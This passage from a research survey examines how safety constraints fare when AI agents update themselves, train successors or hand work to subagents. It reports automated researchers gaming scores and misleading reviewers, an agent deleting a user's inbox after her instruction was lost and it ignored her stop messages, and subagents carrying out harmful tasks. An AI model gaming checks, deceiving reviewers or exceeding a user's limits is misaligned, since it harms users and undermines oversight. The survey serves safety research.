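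The tests used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Agents that updated themselves completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and update type, but in every combination some of them failed safety tests that their paired agents passed. The results show that these failures happen in newer models, but not how often, because the researchers revised each test up to five times to find a version that the updated agent failed and the paired agent passed. The paired agents' perfect record is therefore partly a result of this search. Kimi K2.5 also wrote the revisions and judged the results. The agents' written reasoning often showed the change in behaviour, and a monitor that read it prevented unsafe acts with few false alarms.

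Self-improvement can also make an agent more cautious if the update rule rewards caution. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes FATE, a method that trains an agent on records of its own failures. Over successive rounds, agents complied with fewer harmful requests and made more valid refusals, while still doing their ordinary tasks. This fits the other experiments, in which the agents that lost caution were learning from tasks where acting was always right, so their training did not teach them when to stop.

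### What a successor can inherit through unrelated data

A developer might train a new model on text that an older one has written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on the older model's traits even when the text is unrelated to them, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, then train a "student" model on those numbers. Sometimes the student shows the same preference, replying with phrases like "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

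The student usually has to start as the same model as the teacher. A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Suppose its output on number tasks is u + v, and v alone determines how cautious it is with dangerous requests. Both weights start at 1 in both teacher and student. Extra safety training then raises the teacher's v to 2, so the teacher outputs 3 on number tasks while the student still outputs 2. Training the student to match the teacher's output raises u and v equally, because they affect the output equally, and the student ends with u = 1.5 and v = 1.5. It has picked up half of the teacher's extra caution from numbers alone. If the teacher had instead lost its caution and its v had fallen to 0, the same process would have lowered the student's v to 0.5.

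Now suppose the student is a different model whose output on number tasks is u − v, with u = 3 and v = 1. Its output also starts at 2 and has to reach 3. Training raises u to 3.5 and lowers v to 0.5, so the student becomes less cautious by imitating a more cautious teacher. The numbers carried information about the teacher's weights, and only a student that uses its weights in the same way could learn it.

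For larger models, the same argument works for one small training step. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d, its outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training examples. A step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The component of this movement along d is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative, so the step cannot take the student further from the teacher in that direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It does not guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait, and in experiments the student only sometimes does.

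A cautious model might pass on some of its caution to a successor built from the same starting model, even through data about mathematics or code. It might also pass on a hidden fault, and removing every harmful sentence from the data would not prevent this. Neither effect is reflective stability, because the model does not choose what it passes on.

Researchers don't yet know how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small version of Google's Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Its experiments use open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training service. If this explanation is right, whether a successor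 inherits hidden traits may depend on how its developer trains it, as well as on which model it starts from.

### Models that make other models safer

Developers already use models to help build successor models, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges. Some researchers have asked whether models can also help make those successors safe. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that trains other models, with little human help, to be less prone to faults such as flattery and political bias. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the largest test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

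Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, write it up and submit the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model on one processor for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model, so the agents never saw the test questions.

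The score for each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that the training closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed 0.3 of a 0.6 gap, or 50 per cent. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40 per cent. The agents therefore gained little from fixing one test and neglecting the rest. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

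The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap. For every kind of failure, the leading method also improved the model's performance on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The gains mostly persisted in longer conversations with an automated auditor and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

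Under the experiment's rules, the agents could not train the target on their own writing or on text from any stronger model, and about three-quarters of the methods used text the target had produced itself. The targets were also different models from Claude. The agents' traits therefore had little chance of passing into the models they trained through subliminal learning.

### A model aligning a stronger one

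In the experiment closest to a real succession, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial safety-related training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 could supply only training data, and it tried more than 50 sets in about 60 hours. The best set contained around 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Training on it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

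This is good evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one on faults that people already know how to measure. It is weaker evidence that the resulting model was nearly as safe as the released one, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for this particular audit, and Anthropic's own training has to cover much more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The Absolute-Zero models lost caution during that kind of training, so a successor might start careful and become less so once it began to learn its job.

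The experiment also provides little evidence about what a model would pass on if it made the choice itself, because people chose the ten failures, wrote the rules and selected the measures. Similarly, suppose the kitchen robot's owner asks it to build a careful helper and tests every candidate with a tray of glasses. If the robot builds a good helper, it has shown that it knows how to, but it might still build a careless one when nobody has asked for care.

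### Stated policy and measured behaviour

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. For a model that trains other models, the ban on deception would rule out hiding a training method's effects from the people or systems that review it. The document applies to Anthropic's main production models and does not necessarily cover models used only internally or for research, some of which might train other models.

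A published rule is evidence of what a developer wants, and the experiments with automated researchers give some idea of how well a released Claude model follows it. Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules, for instance by rewording copied material until it could pass as generic. Some runs involved more than one of these. None of the methods Chen and colleagues finally reported came from a run with cheating.

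The agents therefore tried to mislead the reviewer in about 0.5 per cent of runs. The true rate could be higher, because the final check relied on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the work, and it may miss tricks that it considers reasonable. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring.

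Such lapses matter more when models do more of the work and people check it less closely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generates more code. Much of that code may not affect how cautious the next model is, but reviewers with more to read are more likely to miss a trick hidden in a training method.

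## What happens when language models delegate to subagents

A language-model agent can also lose caution without retraining, by handing part of its work to another model. A lead model receives a request, splits it into smaller jobs and writes instructions for each one. Software then starts a subagent for each job. The subagent often sees only those instructions, not the conversation that led to them. It uses the tools it needs, such as a search engine or an email program, and returns its result. The lead model then merges the results into one answer. A subagent may also delegate part of its own job.

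*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation should transfer authority and responsibility along with the task, and that the instructions should state the subagent's role, its resource limits and how often it must report. It also recommends that the lead agent keep splitting a task until someone can verify the result of each piece. The paper doesn't test these recommendations.

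Suppose a user asks an assistant to sort out her inbox but not to delete anything until she agrees. The assistant gives the newsletters to one subagent and the receipts to another. Caution about deleting can reach the subagents in three ways.

| Where the caution sits | What a handoff keeps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | All of it, if the subagent is the same model | The model acts differently in another role, or the weights don't cover this owner's rule |
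| Written instructions | Only what the lead copies | The lead leaves the rule out or softens it |
| Permissions enforced by software | The limits, whatever the models read or write | The permissions are too broad, or can't express the rule |

### The same weights in a different role

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether two copies of a model are as cautious together as one copy is alone. They gave six models 49 harmful tasks that divide naturally into parts. Each model first worked alone. Then one copy acted as the lead and could pass work to a second copy, which saw only the lead's instructions.

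| Model | Carried out in full, alone | Carried out in full by the subagent | Lead passed on the harmful request | Lead removed the harm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% | 2% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% | 2% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% | 31% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% | 65% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24% | 20% | 16% | 27% |

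Ying and colleagues conclude that delegation makes most of these models more harmful. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they include cases where the subagent fully followed instructions from which the lead had already removed the harm. DeepSeek's lead removed the harm in only 24 per cent of tasks, so its subagent must have carried out a harmful request in at least 53 per cent, well above the 31 per cent for one copy working alone. The same calculation for Qwen3-Max gives a minimum of only 12 per cent, which is no worse than when it works alone. The lead's instructions also pressured it to finish.

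A further test gave the subagents tools in a simulated environment. DeepSeek's subagent made a malicious tool call in 65 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5's and Gemini's did so in 35 per cent. This is better evidence of harm, but the models working alone had no tools, so the test doesn't show how much delegation added to the harm. Claude's subagent made no malicious calls. Its lead refused 33 per cent of tasks, down from 71 per cent, but the subagent refused 65 per cent.

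Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management research, the "zone of indifference", for the instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, each agent may pass on a doubtful request because nothing in its own part looks forbidden.

Shared weights also can't supply a rule that the model never learned in training. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, with rules particular to one organisation, such as a ban on purchases above $100. Seven models obeyed both kinds while they could read them. After software condensed the conversation, which could remove the rule, violations rose by 6 percentage points for the general norms and by 50 for the organisation's own rules. The owner's request to approve every deletion is closer to an organisation's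 own rule, so whether a model follows it depends mostly on whether the request is in the text the model receives.

### The deleted inbox

The software in Chen's test used compaction, which most long-running agents need. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. This works like a handoff from the agent to itself, because the summary is all the agent still has of the older part.

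In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, used an AI agent called OpenClaw on her email. Fortune (2026) quoted her post about "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent four messages, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands to clear old mail.

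Yue said the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

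Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox under an instruction not to act until told to. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. This makes Yue's diagnosis plausible, though the experiment can't confirm what happened to her inbox.

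### How much survives a handoff

Suppose each handoff keeps a written constraint with probability 0.95, independently of the others. After five handoffs, the constraint survives with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If the owner gave three such constraints, all three survive with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. The loss would not build up if the software attached the owner's original words to every handoff, just as a line of quantilizers avoids a growing risk by keeping the original distribution.

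Real handoffs can be much worse than 0.95. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied office tasks in which an action, such as sending a document outside the company, needed an approval that nobody had given. One model call identified the missing approval, another wrote a handoff and a third chose an action. The researchers varied the handoff style across 1,296 runs with six model configurations.

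| Style of handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 77% | 61% |
| Text shortened over several steps | 97% | 32% |
| Existing plan placed before the requirement | 65% | 29% |

A handoff could mention the approval requirement without presenting it as binding, so searching for the word "approval" would not catch the problem. In one example, the handoff described approval as a formality that should not delay the deadline, and the last model acknowledged that approval was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

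Sun and colleagues prompted the models to write these styles of handoff, and told the last model to treat the handoff as authoritative. The percentages therefore show the effect bad handoffs can have, not how often they occur. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose the forbidden action, while one DeepSeek configuration chose it in 58 per cent of runs.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rules were missing from successive summaries during long programming jobs. The agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93.

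About 36 per cent of the rules were left after ten summaries, far more than the simple calculation predicts. Each rule had about a 69 per cent chance of surviving the first summary, and at that rate only about 3 per cent would have been left after ten. A likely reason is that the average combines models that kept most of the rules with models that dropped most of them. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. An average survival rate may therefore be far too low or far too high for a particular system.

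Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6 per cent of the statements about what to build, but 37 per cent of those about what not to do or touch. An agent that forgets what it is building can look at its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation, in which case the agent can't recover it. Wang and colleagues ran a broader set of tests, in which the methods they compared kept an average of 17 per cent of the constraints, though most of those methods used smaller models.

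The cause seems to be the missing text rather than the length of the conversation. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped the constraints in 87 per cent of cases when their summary omitted them, and never when it kept them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an overview of this work, draws a similar distinction between shortening a conversation and rewriting it. Software can shorten a conversation by replacing old tool outputs with placeholders, which leaves the user's words unchanged.

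The model that writes a summary can matter more than the agent that reads it. Chen had three models write summaries for one another. The agents broke the rule in 7 to 13 per cent of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33 to 93 per cent when DeepSeek did. GLM-5.1 broke it in 53 per cent of cases when reading DeepSeek's summaries. Each figure comes from only 15 cases, but the differences are large. A developer who tests a subagent with carefully written instructions may therefore learn little about how it will behave when a lead agent writes them carelessly.

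### Keeping the rule outside the conversation

The surrounding software can copy a rule so that no model has to retain it. Chen had the software put the rule back, unchanged, after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens (short pieces of text) to the context. The violation rate fell from 30 per cent to 0 across the seven models. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect the user's constraints in a separate list, and the list kept over 90 per cent of them.

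Restoring the text also helped in Sun and colleagues' study. They ran 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two models, which chose the forbidden action 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers restored the full requirement, the models never chose that action. When they instead left the handoffs as they were and told the models to check for authorisation, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent, but a later agent that read a damaged handoff without that instruction could make the same mistake.

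A model can still disobey a rule it can read. In the inbox experiment, repeating the owner's instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Permissions are stronger because they work even when the model disobeys. Suppose the owner gives the lead read-only access to her email, and the software gives subagents no more access than the lead has. A subagent then can't delete anything through that access, even if its instructions tell it to.

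Some products already pass on limits like this. According to ZeroClaw Labs' *Delegation & SubAgents*, the documentation for an agent system, a subagent started as a copy of its parent inherits the parent's security policy and permissions, minus any that the parent removes. The subagent can't gain powers its parent lacks, but it may still have more than its job requires. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the permissions the job needs, and that the software grant access to sensitive systems only until the job ends. In the inbox example, the software could allow messages to be deleted once the owner had approved a list of them.

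Permissions work less well for rules that depend on judgement. Software can block every deletion, but it can't easily enforce "don't send anything that would upset my sister". Permissions can also block one way of doing something but leave another, for instance if a subagent has no delete button but can run commands that delete mail. And an agent with valid permissions may misuse them because a message or web page has misled it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that this is hard to prevent in advance because the agent chooses each tool call as it goes, partly based on documents and messages nobody has vetted.

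*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes combining the two methods. The system would store each constraint as a signed record, pass it to every subagent and check it before any critical action. The lead agent couldn't then soften a requirement by rewording it, but someone would still have to write the constraint in a form the system could check.

### What the developers ask for

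OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes the commitment that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", which gives every policy and instruction a level of authority so that a model can decide between conflicting ones. When instructions leave gaps, the model should fill in the details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

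A ranking of instructions helps a subagent only if the subagent receives the relevant instructions. If it can read both the owner's request to approve deletions and the lead's order to delete the newsletters, it can decide that the owner's request comes first. If the lead passed on only the order, the subagent sees no conflict and has to rely on its general caution about side effects, but deleting old newsletters may not look risky.

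Anthropic says the content of its constitution for Claude "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. Caution learned this way is mainly in the model's weights, so a subagent running on the same Claude model would share it. The constitution cannot include an individual owner's rule about her inbox, so the lead agent or the software still has to pass that rule to the subagent.

### Accident and incentive

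In Armstrong's grid, the robot builds an unrestricted helper because the helper lets it score higher. In these experiments, by contrast, the models mostly seem to lose constraints by accident. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. The models dropped many constraints even though the prompt asked for constraints to be kept.

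The two problems need different fixes. An exact copy of the penalty does not restrain the helper that Armstrong's robot builds, but restoring the exact requirement was enough to stop the forbidden actions in Sun and colleagues' tests. Better summarisers should also lose fewer requirements by accident, whereas a more capable robot would be better at finding helpers that escape its penalty.

Training could reward such accidental omissions. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes programming software, includes its Composer model's own summaries in the model's reinforcement learning. If the reward counted only finished tasks, a summary that left out "ask before deleting" could score higher because the agent would no longer stop to ask. The model might then learn to leave out such instructions, even if nobody intended it to.
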